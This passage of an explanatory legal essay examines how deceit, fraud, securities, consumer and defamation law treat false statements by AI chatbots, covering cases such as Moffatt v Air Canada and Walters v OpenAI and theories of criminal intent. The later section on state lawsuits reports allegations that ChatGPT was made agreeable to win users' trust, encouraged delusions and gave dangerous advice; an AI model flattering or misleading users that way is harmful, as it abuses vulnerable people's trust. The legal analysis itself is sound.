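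Lord Herschell's first reason was precedent. He found no earlier decision holding someone liable for deceit when he honestly believed what he said, and no suggestion of such a rule before 1867. He also thought that carelessness and fraud were different wrongs, and that "mischief" would follow if judges blurred them. The directors' lawyers had argued that the Court of Appeal's rule would make every negligent or wrong-headed man a fraudulent one. Lord Herschell saw much to be said for holding people liable for careless prospectuses, but thought that Parliament should do it openly, without judges stretching the word "fraud".

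A speaker cannot escape liability simply by claiming to have believed something absurd. The weaker the grounds for a belief, the harder it is to accept that anyone held it, and Lord Herschell would have treated a man who "shut his eyes to the facts" as a liar. He tested the directors' evidence by asking whether a reasonable man in their position might well have believed the same thing, much as English juries now test a defendant's denial of foresight. It helped the directors that a general who reported to the Board of Trade on the tramway had made the same mistake about the Act.

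The outcome still depended heavily on the trial judge's trust in the directors. Several of them had improperly taken money from the company's promoters. Lord Halsbury agreed to the result but admitted he was "not altogether satisfied" about the facts.

### How later law filled the gap

The following year, Parliament passed the Directors' Liability Act 1890, which made directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them.

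Other careless speakers escaped liability for much longer. In Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963), an advertising agency asked a bank about the finances of one of the bank's customers and lost more than £17,000 after relying on the favourable reply. The House of Lords accepted that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to the person relying on it, even without a contract between them. This is the basis of the English claim for negligent misrepresentation. The agency still lost its case because the bank had expressly answered "without responsibility".

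The Misrepresentation Act 1967 made it easier to claim against the other party to a contract, because the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. If a false statement persuaded the claimant to sign, the party who made it must pay for the loss unless he proves that he believed it on reasonable grounds.

### Fraud as a crime

Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to gain by it or to expose someone else to a loss. The person must know that the representation is, or might be, untrue or misleading. The prosecution does not have to show that anyone believed it or lost money. The Act also covers false representations made to a machine, such as typing in a stolen card number, but has no matching provision for those made by a machine.

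Dishonesty is a separate requirement, and the leading case on it is Ivey v Genting (2017). Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, won £7.7 million at a London casino after persuading the croupier to turn certain cards around, so that he could later recognise them by tiny differences on their backs. The casino refused to pay, and he sued. Ivey sincerely regarded the trick as legitimate, but the Supreme Court ruled that he had cheated. It also set out a test for dishonesty. Courts first establish what the person actually knew or believed about the facts, then judge the conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people. The person's own opinion of whether it was dishonest does not matter. The test was not binding, because the case concerned cheating, but the Court of Appeal adopted it for criminal trials in 2020.

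The American federal offence of wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money or property through important falsehoods sent by phone, internet or other interstate communications. Prosecutors must prove an intent to defraud. Defendants who genuinely believed their statements therefore have a defence, even if the belief was unreasonable, although many courts treat reckless indifference to the truth as equivalent to knowing that a statement is false. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), the Supreme Court held that the defendant does not have to intend the victim to lose money overall.

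### Scienter in securities fraud

Securities fraud in American law requires a state of mind called *scienter*. In Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder (1976), customers of a Chicago brokerage had given its president money for investment accounts that did not exist. They sued the brokerage's auditors for failing to discover that the president allowed nobody else to open his mail. The Supreme Court held that negligence is not enough under the main federal ban on securities fraud. The ban covers "manipulative or deceptive" devices, and the Court thought those words implied an "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". The Court left open whether recklessness could ever be enough. Lower courts have since accepted it, usually in an extreme form close to knowledge.

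A 1995 statute also requires investors to allege facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter before they can use the courts to obtain a company's internal documents. In Tellabs v. Makor (2007), the Supreme Court held that the inference must be "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference" of innocence. If fraud and an honest mistake explain the alleged facts equally well, the case can continue.

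When Tellabs returned to the appeals court, Judge Posner considered whether investors must identify the employee who had the guilty knowledge. He imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. He argued that investors could allege the company had scienter without naming anyone, because officials who knew the truth must have approved such a dramatic announcement.

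### Consumer law looks at the audience

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in American commerce. Under a 1983 policy statement by the Commission, which enforces the ban, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something that matters to their decisions. The Commission does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. If the company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the Commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would interpret it.

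The company's knowledge matters again when regulators seek money. The Commission can obtain an order to stop a deceptive practice without proving knowledge, but many of its routes to civil penalties require proof that the company knew, or in the circumstances must have known, that it was breaking the rules. Florida's equivalent law has a lower threshold. According to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, the state can seek up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation, which includes violations the company should have known about.

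### One false mileage, four sellers

Suppose a car dealer's online advertisement gives a car's mileage as 40,000 when the true figure is 90,000. A customer relies on the advertisement and pays £4,000 too much. There are four versions of the dealer:

- He lies. He has seen the service records and knows the true figure.
- He does not care. He has no idea what the mileage is, and makes up a number that will sell the car.
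- He is careless. He copies the figure from an old advertisement and believes it, but the service records are in the glove box and he never looks.
- He is innocently wrong. He checks the odometer and the records, but a previous owner has altered both without leaving a trace.

The table assumes that each rule's other requirements are met, such as the customer's reliance and the dealer's wish to profit. Securities law does not cover cars, so in that row the same false figure appears in a statement to investors about a company's fleet.

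| Rule | Lies | Does not care | Careless | Innocently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit (England) | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Fraud Act 2006 (UK) | Guilty | Guilty if he knew that the figure might be false and the jury finds him dishonest | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Wire fraud (US) | Guilty | Guilty in courts that accept reckless indifference | Not guilty | Not guilty |
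| Securities fraud (US) | Liable | Usually liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Liable | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |

A court would find it hard to tell the dealer who did not care whether his figure was true from the one who was careless. Both gave a figure they had not checked, but only the first realised he was guessing. The court would have to infer that from evidence such as how the dealer had described other cars.

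The innocent dealer may still have to give the money back. English courts can undo a contract brought about by a false statement, even if the speaker believed it, and can also treat the mileage as a promise. In Dick Bentley v Harold Smith (1965), a dealer said that a car had done only 20,000 miles since its engine was replaced. The true figure was about 100,000. The Court of Appeal did not need to find fraud. It held that the dealer had promised the figure was right, because he had been in a position to find out the car's history. Eight years earlier, the same court had held that a private seller was not liable for giving the wrong year for his car, because he had trusted a forged logbook and had no special means of knowing better.

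### Replacing the seller with a chatbot

Now suppose the dealer installs a chatbot on his website. A customer asks about the car, the chatbot's reply gives the mileage as 40,000, and no employee sees the conversation. The customer has lost the same £4,000.

If a chatbot believes nothing, it makes every statement "without belief in its truth", so a literal reading of Lord Herschell's test would make all its false answers fraudulent, even those that no amount of care could have prevented. He can't have meant that. Earlier in his speech he described a speaker with no belief as one who is "conscious that he knows not whether it be true or false". That person deceives people by appearing to know something he is aware he doesn't know. Researchers have looked for something like belief inside language models, and some define AI deception by its effects instead, but the court decisions so far have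 not relied on either approach.

A customer who alleges deceit therefore has to look for a person behind the chatbot. If the dealer instructed it to give every mileage as below 50,000, the chatbot is no more of an obstacle to the claim than a printed leaflet would be. If he learned that it was making up mileages and left it running because the false figures sold cars, a court could reasonably find that he had shut his eyes to the truth. The difficult case is a dealer who knows only that language models sometimes make mistakes. Over thousands of conversations, he can be practically certain that some customer will receive a false figure, much as the drinks manufacturer knows that some bottle will explode, but he has no belief about the particular car or answer that the customer is complaining about.

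### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal avoided the question of belief by looking at carelessness. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the same website that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36, applied within the week, and spent months trying to get a refund. An Air Canada employee eventually conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

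Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. Air Canada made it negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

None of these concerns what the chatbot or anyone at Air Canada believed. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for all of the website, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

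The weakest part of the decision is its treatment of negligence. Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers did not discuss how the company had tested it or what a careful airline would have done. He found a lack of reasonable care mainly because the answer was wrong and the company had no good explanation. If courts generally reasoned this way, liability for chatbots would be close to strict. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases, in which courts had held people liable for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

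Rivers probably reached the right result. Air Canada wrote the refund rules and could check its chatbot's answer far more easily than a grieving customer could. The dealer in Dick Bentley lost for the same reason.

### ChatGPT and the radio host

Defamation is a false statement to a third person that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, a private person who sues must usually prove at least negligence. Public figures must prove "actual malice", which the Supreme Court defined in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) as knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. The Court later explained that recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth of the statement. In Sullivan, the Court also ruled that the claimant must prove this state of mind in the people at the newspaper who were responsible for the publication,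 but there may be no such people when a chatbot produces the statement.

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, brought one of the first American cases. In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. The summary falsely described the suit as accusing Walters, who had no part in it, of fraud and embezzlement. Riehl did not publish the claim, but Walters sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

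The Georgia court refused to dismiss the suit early but ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* lists three independent grounds for the decision. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) notes that the judge relied partly on the warnings OpenAI gives users.

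The second ground was fault. Walters showed neither negligence nor actual malice, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). To prove actual malice, he needed evidence that someone at OpenAI knew or strongly suspected that this particular statement was false, not just that ChatGPT could make mistakes. Nobody at OpenAI had seen the statement. The third ground was that he had suffered no loss, as he admitted when OpenAI's lawyers questioned him. He could not claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

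Walters is a limited precedent because it is a trial court's decision about a sceptical journalist who had the means to check the answer, and a claimant who said he had not been harmed. A less expert reader might reasonably believe a similar answer, and an employer who believed one might turn down a job applicant because of it. The ruling on actual malice is harder to distinguish, because developers almost never see an answer before the user does.

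Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that it makes no sense to ask whether a language model acted with actual malice, because it has no intentions, and that comparing it with a negligent journalist makes no more sense. They would treat it as a potentially defective product. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test for defamatory errors, respond to new problems and warn users about the risk, though a warning would not excuse a poor design. A person who prompts a model to obtain damaging claims about a public figure, true or not, would have actual malice in the usual way.

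Courts require proof of actual malice so that the fear of lawsuits does not silence people who criticise the powerful. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to software, which cannot be intimidated. But developers can be intimidated, and if every false statement about a senator could lead to a lawsuit over the model's design, the easiest way to avoid lawsuits might be to stop the model discussing senators. Ayres and Balkin reply that American law generally gives speech the same protection whether it is protecting speakers or their audience, and that the audience's interest does not excuse a speaker who acts with actual malice. Their reply only partly answers the objection, because they propose to hold developers liable for negligence in cases where a newspaper would be liable only for actual malice.

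### Suits against Meta and Google

Later claimants have tried to prove what Walters could not, that people at the company knew about the falsehood. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, found in 2024 that Meta's AI was falsely linking him to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He sued in April 2025, alleging that he had alerted Meta months earlier and that the false claims had continued. Once a company's staff know about a particular falsehood, a claimant can argue that they were reckless to let the system repeat it. No court ruled on that argument, because Meta settled in August 2025. Meta also took Starbuck on as an adviser on political bias in its AI.

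Starbuck sued Google that October over false statements by its models that accused him of sexual crimes, and again alleged that he had complained beforehand. The following month, Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss the case.

Wolf River Electric, a solar-energy company in Minnesota, also sued Google in 2025. It alleged that an AI-written summary in Google's search results had wrongly named it as a target of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, and that customers had cancelled contracts as a result. Wolf River avoids two of the weaknesses in Walters's case because it alleges specific financial losses and, if the court treats it as a private company, can rely on negligence. Neither case against Google had produced a ruling on fault by the end of 2025.

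### What the attorneys general allege

In 2026, state attorneys general began suing OpenAI under consumer law. Florida sued in June, and eight other states followed on 14 October. Texas filed a similar suit later that month (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*), and California filed another in November (KSBY, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*). The states have not yet proved their allegations. Florida asked for a temporary injunction in September, and *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists it as under deliberation.

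The suits allege both that OpenAI deceived people about its product and that ChatGPT's words misled them. These two kinds of claim raise different questions about intent.

The first is an ordinary consumer case. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites advertisements that assure parents ChatGPT is safe for teenagers and show it helping to run a 2,000-acre farm. It also cites a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was like having a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida alleges that the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can give false or invented information.

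Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify unfounded claims of safety as the main charge in the eight October suits. The states object to the age ratings OpenAI gave its app and to its failure to keep a pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases its allegation of misleading statements on OpenAI's assurances about how securely it tests and monitors its models, not on ChatGPT's answers to users.

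People made all these statements, and other people approved them, so a court can examine test results, internal messages and testimony from former employees. The states can show a deceptive practice without proving that anyone lied. A court might dismiss Altman's remark as a boast that no sensible customer would take literally, but an age rating or a pledge about computing power is easier to check. One of Florida's ten counts is harder to prove. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state also alleges fraudulent misrepresentation, for which it would normally have to prove that someone knew a statement was false.

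The second kind of claim concerns what ChatGPT told its users. The October suits refer to dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and replies that encouraged delusions. Florida quotes a conversation in which ChatGPT denied that the Holocaust "was about extermination", and cites research that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news.

Florida mostly uses these answers as evidence for the first claim. Its section on ChatGPT's unreliability comes directly after its section on OpenAI's advertising, and it cites the false answers to show that the advertising was untrue. The answers only have to be wrong often enough to show this, regardless of whether ChatGPT believed or intended anything.

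Other allegations are that the conversation itself is deceptive. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises the states' theory that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend". Pretending usually requires an intention to mislead, which would be very hard to prove about a chatbot. But the states also allege that OpenAI chose the friendly manner to keep people using the product. Company records could support or refute that claim, because it concerns a decision made by people.

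A state could also argue that each false answer is a deceptive practice in itself. It would not need to prove belief, but it would have to show that a reasonable user who had seen the warnings would still rely on the answer. Walters lost on a similar question. The state's argument is stronger when the users are children, because a warning that was enough for a journalist who had the court papers may not be enough for a 14-year-old asking about medication.

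OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the allegations may all concern earlier events, though the states doubt that the current version is any safer.

### Where a missing belief matters

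A chatbot's false statement can meet the tests for deceit, criminal fraud, securities fraud or actual malice only if a person planned the falsehood, learned of it and let it continue, or deliberately avoided finding out. Without such a person, even Judge Posner's generous approach to corporate knowledge fails. If a company's chatbot told investors that the company had sold a million cars when it had sold none, they could not infer that an informed official had approved the answer, because nobody approves a chatbot's answers one by one.

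Consumer law and contractual promises do not have this difficulty. A negligence claim is also still possible, but its prospects depend on who has to prove what. Walters had to show that OpenAI was careless, which is hard for an outsider who knows little about how a company builds and tests its models. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the business has to show that it reasonably believed the statement. Our car dealer had no belief about what his chatbot told the customer, so the Act, read literally, would make him liable however carefully he had chosen and tested the software. An English court might avoid this harsh result by treating his general confidence in the chatbot as belief in each of its answers. He would still have to show that his confidence was reasonable, which he is far better placed to do than his customer.

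These alternatives mostly help customers. Someone who is only the subject of a chatbot's answer has bought nothing and relied on nothing, so she has to use defamation law. If she is an American politician and the chatbot falsely accuses her of a crime, she must prove actual malice. Until someone tells the developer about the answer, there may be no human knowledge to prove. She may not learn of the accusation herself, because the conversation was private.

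## The view that responsibility requires a guilty mind

One old view of responsibility holds that the state should punish people only for harm they meant to cause, knew they were causing or consciously risked. Someone who does damage through an honest mistake may have to pay for it but is not a criminal. Nobody at OpenAI knew what ChatGPT had written about Mark Walters, and under this view that kind of ignorance should rule out guilt.

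The US Supreme Court's classic statement of this view comes from the case of Morissette, a fruit-stand operator who went deer hunting in December 1948 on an Air Force practice bombing range in Michigan. He found no deer but came across heaps of spent bomb casings, some of which had been rusting there for years. To cover the cost of his trip, he loaded three tons of them onto his truck, flattened them with a tractor and sold them in Flint for $84. He worked in daylight, and when investigators came he told them everything he had done and said he had thought the casings were abandoned.

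Prosecutors charged him with stealing and knowingly converting government property. Converting property means treating someone else's belongings as one's own. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider what Morissette had believed. He said the only question about intent was whether Morissette had meant to take the casings, which Morissette admitted. When the defence lawyer objected that theft requires a criminal intent, the judge answered that it was "presumed by his own act". The jury convicted him.

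In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court overturned Morissette's conviction for converting casings he took from government land. Justice Jackson wrote that wrongdoing "must be conscious to be criminal", and compared the principle to a child's "But I didn't mean to." Morissette did not have to know the law to be guilty, but he had to know the facts that made the taking wrongful. If he believed that nobody wanted the casings, he could not have knowingly converted them. The jurors might still have disbelieved him, since he knew he was on government land and never asked permission. Jackson added that the government could probably have sued him for the value of the casings, because good faith is generally no defence to a civil claim for conversion.

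### Fairness

Jeremy Bentham argued that it was pointless to punish people who act by mistake, under duress or while insane, because the threat of punishment cannot influence them. The Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in the essays collected in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), replied that punishing them might still deter other people, including those who hope to escape punishment by faking an excuse. If deterrence were all that mattered, the government might be right to jail Morissette as a warning to other scrap collectors.

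Hart objected that this would be unfair to Morissette, because the state may punish someone only if he had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law when he acted. This limit lets people plan their lives, since they know that the police will leave them alone as long as they choose to obey the law. That assurance doesn't help someone who cannot tell that he is breaking it. American courts protect a similar interest when they strike down vague criminal statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* explains that such statutes may give people no fair warning that they risk punishment.

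The argument does not quite establish that guilt requires awareness. Morissette could have asked about the casings before he drove off with them. Hart himself accepted that the state may punish negligence, provided the particular person could have taken the care he failed to take. The American theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan disagree, arguing in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that someone who has not noticed a risk has, at that moment, no reason to behave differently. That is hard to accept when a surgeon leaves a swab inside a patient because she never got into the habit of counting them.

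### Danger

Intent also indicates how likely someone is to do harm. If a guard had stopped Morissette and told him that the Air Force still wanted its casings, he would presumably have gone home, but a thief might have come back after dark. When someone who intends a result fails, he changes his method and tries again. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to C.W., a singer in Colorado whom he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, and each time he opened a new account.

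Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later became a Supreme Court justice, used this reasoning in *The Common Law* (1881) to explain why the law punishes attempts. A man who lights a match beside a haystack has done no damage. His intention to burn the haystack matters because it makes a fire likely.

But danger and a guilty mind do not always go together. A man who murders the one person he hates may never hurt anyone again, while a habitually inattentive driver may kill several people without wishing harm to any of them. The danger argument is a good reason to treat intentional wrongdoers more severely, but a weaker reason to acquit everyone else.

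### Liberty

The guilty-mind requirement also protects people who never appear in court. If an honest mistake could lead to prison, sensible people would avoid anything that might look like a crime, including many lawful and useful activities.

For example, federal prosecutors charged two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, with prescribing controlled drugs without authority. A prescription is valid only if the doctor issues it for "a legitimate medical purpose" in the usual course of practice. The judges at both trials told jurors to measure the doctors' good faith against generally accepted medical standards. The juries convicted both men, and Ruan received more than 20 years in prison and Kahn 25, according to the US Supreme Court.

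In *Ruan v. United States* (2022) the Supreme Court held that a doctor's guilt depends on his own state of mind, not on that of a hypothetical reasonable doctor. Once a doctor produces evidence that he was authorised to prescribe, prosecutors must prove that he knew he was exceeding his authority or intended to. The Court left the appeals courts to decide whether the jury instructions at the two trials had met this standard. One of the Court's reasons was "overdeterrence", the risk that a doctor who could go to prison for misjudging the vague rule on valid prescriptions would turn away patients in severe pain. The government warned that bad doctors would escape conviction by claiming eccentric views about medicine. The Court replied that prosecutors could prove knowledge from circumstantial evidence, as they do in other cases.

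After his wife left him in 2010, Anthony Elonis posted violent rap lyrics on Facebook about her, his co-workers and a kindergarten class. He added disclaimers that the lyrics were fictitious, and said that writing them was therapeutic. The trial judge told jurors to convict if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would take the posts as threats. The Supreme Court held in *Elonis v. U.S.* (2015) that this standard amounted to negligence, which was not enough to convict him, even though the statute did not mention any state of mind. An appeals court still upheld his convictions the following year because the evidence that he knew how his posts would come across was overwhelming.

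Counterman sent C.W. messages that included "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." C.W. stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. The Colorado courts asked only whether a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, accepted that a threat frightens its target whatever the sender was thinking, and that the Constitution does not protect real threats. She still required proof of recklessness, to protect people whose words come close to being threats but are not. Without that requirement, they might stay silent for fear of misjudging the line, being wrongly convicted, or having to pay for a trial.

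Kagan acknowledged that some people who make threats will go free because the state cannot prove what they were thinking. She required recklessness rather than purpose or knowledge because a stricter standard would let a larger number of culpable people escape and add less protection for innocent speakers. Her opinion relied on earlier rulings and common sense about how people behave, not on any measure of how much speech a reasonable-person test suppresses. Justice Barrett, who dissented and favoured that test, pointed out that the law already restricts false advertising regardless of what the advertiser thought. Kagan replied that commercial speech is less easily deterred. Her answer would also help to justify the Federal Trade Commission's power to stop deceptive practices by companies that did not intend to deceive.

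| Case | Test at trial | What the Supreme Court required |
|---|---|---|
| Morissette (government property) | He meant to take the casings | He knew the facts that made the taking wrongful |
| Elonis (threats, under a federal statute) | A reasonable person would foresee that readers would see a threat | Purpose to threaten, or knowledge that readers would see a threat; the Court left recklessness open |
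| Ruan (prescriptions) | He departed from generally accepted medical practice | He knew or intended that the prescription was unauthorised |
| Counterman (threats, under the Constitution) | A reasonable person would see a threat | At least recklessness: he was aware that others could see a threat and sent the message anyway |

### Holmes and the external standard

Holmes acknowledged in *The Common Law* that people care about intent: "Even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." But he thought that criminal law exists mainly to make people behave in certain ways, and that it therefore judges a defendant by an external standard, which is what a person of ordinary prudence would have foreseen given the facts the defendant knew. In his example, a workman on a roof throws down a heavy beam, knowing that there is a busy city street below, and kills someone. The law treats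 him as having foreseen the death, even if it never crossed his mind. Holmes accepted that this standard is hard on people who are naturally slow or clumsy, because he thought that every society sacrifices individuals to the common good.

Holmes applied this standard as a Massachusetts judge in 1884. Pierce, who practised publicly as a physician, had kept a sick woman wrapped in kerosene-soaked flannel for about three days, and she died. Holmes upheld his manslaughter conviction and held that it did not matter whether Pierce had honestly meant to cure her. Viscount Kilmuir later relied on *The Common Law* when the House of Lords restored Jim Smith's murder conviction.

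As a description of the law, Holmes's claim is about half right. A grossly negligent killing can be manslaughter even if the killer noticed no risk. But for murder and many other serious crimes, lawmakers and judges have moved away from his view. Parliament reversed the Smith ruling, and the Supreme Court rejected the "reasonable doctor" standard in Ruan. Holmes's own account of attempts also depends on what the man with the match actually intended.

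Hart's argument about fairness is an objection to the external standard as a justification. Hart would excuse this particular workman if he was incapable of realising that people were below. Few guilty people would escape as a result, because almost anyone who can work on a roof can realise that.

### Crimes without intent

Strict liability offences are a harder problem for this view, because the accused may not have been careless. Jackson traced their history in Morissette. In 1846 an English court held a man liable for possessing adulterated tobacco, although he had no reason to suspect it. Baron Parke explained that officers would very seldom be able to prove knowledge. Three years later a Connecticut court held that a tavern keeper could be guilty of selling drink to a habitual drunkard even if he did not know the customer was one. Factories, traffic and mass-produced food then gave legislators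 many more reasons to pass such laws.

Jackson replied that most of these offences differ in kind from theft or murder. They concern neglect in activities that the state regulates for public safety, and the person in charge can usually prevent a violation with reasonable care. The penalties are generally small, and conviction does little damage to the offender's reputation. When Judge Cardozo upheld a moderate fine on a New York employer in 1918, he expressly left open whether the state could imprison someone for an unintended violation.

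This reply works for adulterated milk, but strict liability also covers more serious crimes. In 1922 the Supreme Court had allowed a prosecution for selling narcotics, an offence that carried up to five years in prison, without proof that the sellers knew what they were selling. Jackson approved that decision on its facts, and he noted that in some sexual offences a reasonable mistake about the victim's age was no defence. Anyone who holds that punishment always requires a guilty mind has to call these rules unjust. Jackson did not call them unjust, and he declined to draw a precise line between crimes that require a mental element and those that do not. He did cite a warning about where the exceptions can lead. Some state courts had stopped requiring intent in sedition cases, where the pressure to convict was strong.

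### When nobody is guilty

On this view, an AI system without a mind cannot be guilty of anything, and the people who make and use it answer only for their own states of mind. Gervais and Nay think it is a mistake to dismiss machine intent because machines lack consciousness, since courts infer human intent from conduct anyway. They cite *Morissette* as an example, but jurors in that case would have used Morissette's openness and candour to decide what he believed. If a machine has no beliefs, its conduct cannot show what it believed.

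Often a person involved with the AI system will have a guilty mind. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Abbott and Sarch describe Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which the sellers shipped to a Swiss gallery. People who send a program to shop at random on the darknet can expect it to buy drugs. The Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, but the authorities eventually returned everything except the Ecstasy. The prosecutor accepted that possessing the drug had been a reasonable way to provoke public debate.

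Abbott and Sarch then suppose that the developers built the program to buy necessities for student rooms, and that it learned from users to search beyond Amazon and to interpret "necessities" more broadly. If it buys Ecstasy in a way that no reasonable developer could have foreseen, none of the developers is guilty. In another of their examples, two expert programmers separately write code for a self-driving car. Their code interacts unforeseeably, and the car steers into people wearing striped shirts. Neither programmer is even negligent. Abbott and Sarch call such cases "Hard AI Crimes", because a machine has done what would be criminal for a human and no identifiable person has acted with a guilty mind.

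They expected almost all AI crimes to be traceable to a person, though they wrote before companies began to deploy agents built on language models. A hard case may also become easier when it happens again. The first death is nobody's crime, but once the car maker's managers learn about the striped shirts, they consciously take a risk by leaving the cars on the road, so a second death may be manslaughter.

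Defenders of the guilty-mind requirement accept that the first death will go unpunished. Otherwise the law would punish programmers who did nothing wrong, which might also deter others from writing safety software. The victim's family may still have a civil claim. Kagan made a similar concession in Counterman, but she was accepting that some wrongdoers would escape for lack of proof. In the striped-shirt case there is no wrongdoer, so on this view the death is an accident, even if the car's behaviour looks deliberate.

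A more serious worry is that developers could protect themselves by learning as little as possible about what their systems do. The rule on wilful blindness does not cover a developer who never looks and so never suspects anything.

### Punishing the machine

In 2010 the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued that courts should be able to convict any entity, including an AI system, that meets all the requirements of an offence, as they already do with corporations. One objection is that a machine cannot meet the requirement of a guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch consider several ways around this. A court could attribute a person's state of mind to the system, much as it attributes an employee's to a company. Legislators could create strict liability offences for AI. Or courts could define a system's mental states by how it behaves. Abbott and Sarch do not claim that any of these would make a machine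 morally responsible.

Hart's argument from fairness does not protect machines. A program with no life to plan loses nothing it cares about when someone switches it off, so doing so without proof of a guilty mind is not unfair to it. Its owner may have a complaint about losing a valuable system. It is also doubtful that switching the program off would count as punishment, because Hart defined punishment as involving pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant, and nothing is unpleasant for a system that feels nothing. Abbott and Sarch leave conscious machines out of their argument as science fiction.

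The danger argument applies to machines much better. As Abbott and Sarch note, an AI system can set targets, assess the results and adjust its behaviour to improve its chances of success. A determined human attacker is dangerous for much the same reasons. Software also adds a danger of scale, because a fault in a car's software can be present in every car that runs it. But engineers can withdraw or rewrite the software without waiting for a trial, and they should do so whether or not the system has a mind.

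Ayres and Balkin's point about defamation implies that the liberty argument protects people rather than programs. A company that faced prosecution for every unforeseeable answer from a useful medical chatbot might withdraw it, just as a doctor who feared prosecution might stop prescribing painkillers.

None of the three arguments gives a good reason to convict a machine. Abbott and Sarch find two other reasons, that the prospect of punishment could deter harm and that a conviction would publicly condemn what happened. They weigh these against three drawbacks. Convicting machines would confuse people about what guilt means, cause hardship for innocent people connected with the system, and risk "rights creep", in which treating machines as offenders encourages people to give them rights as well. They conclude that punishing AI is coherent in theory but unjustified. Modest changes to the criminal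 law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring most of the same benefits with less disruption.

Sceptics, as Abbott and Sarch describe them, think that punishing AI makes no more sense than hitting a computer when it crashes. They are probably right about deterrence, since penalising a careless developer works more directly than convicting its software, but public condemnation is harder to replace. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's response to harmful AI falls short of what the public expects, and call for research into what would satisfy victims. English law has acted against things without minds before. In the reign of Edward I, if a man fell from a tree, the law treated the tree as accursed and confiscated it.

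## The view that what counts is the intent of the people and organisations behind a system

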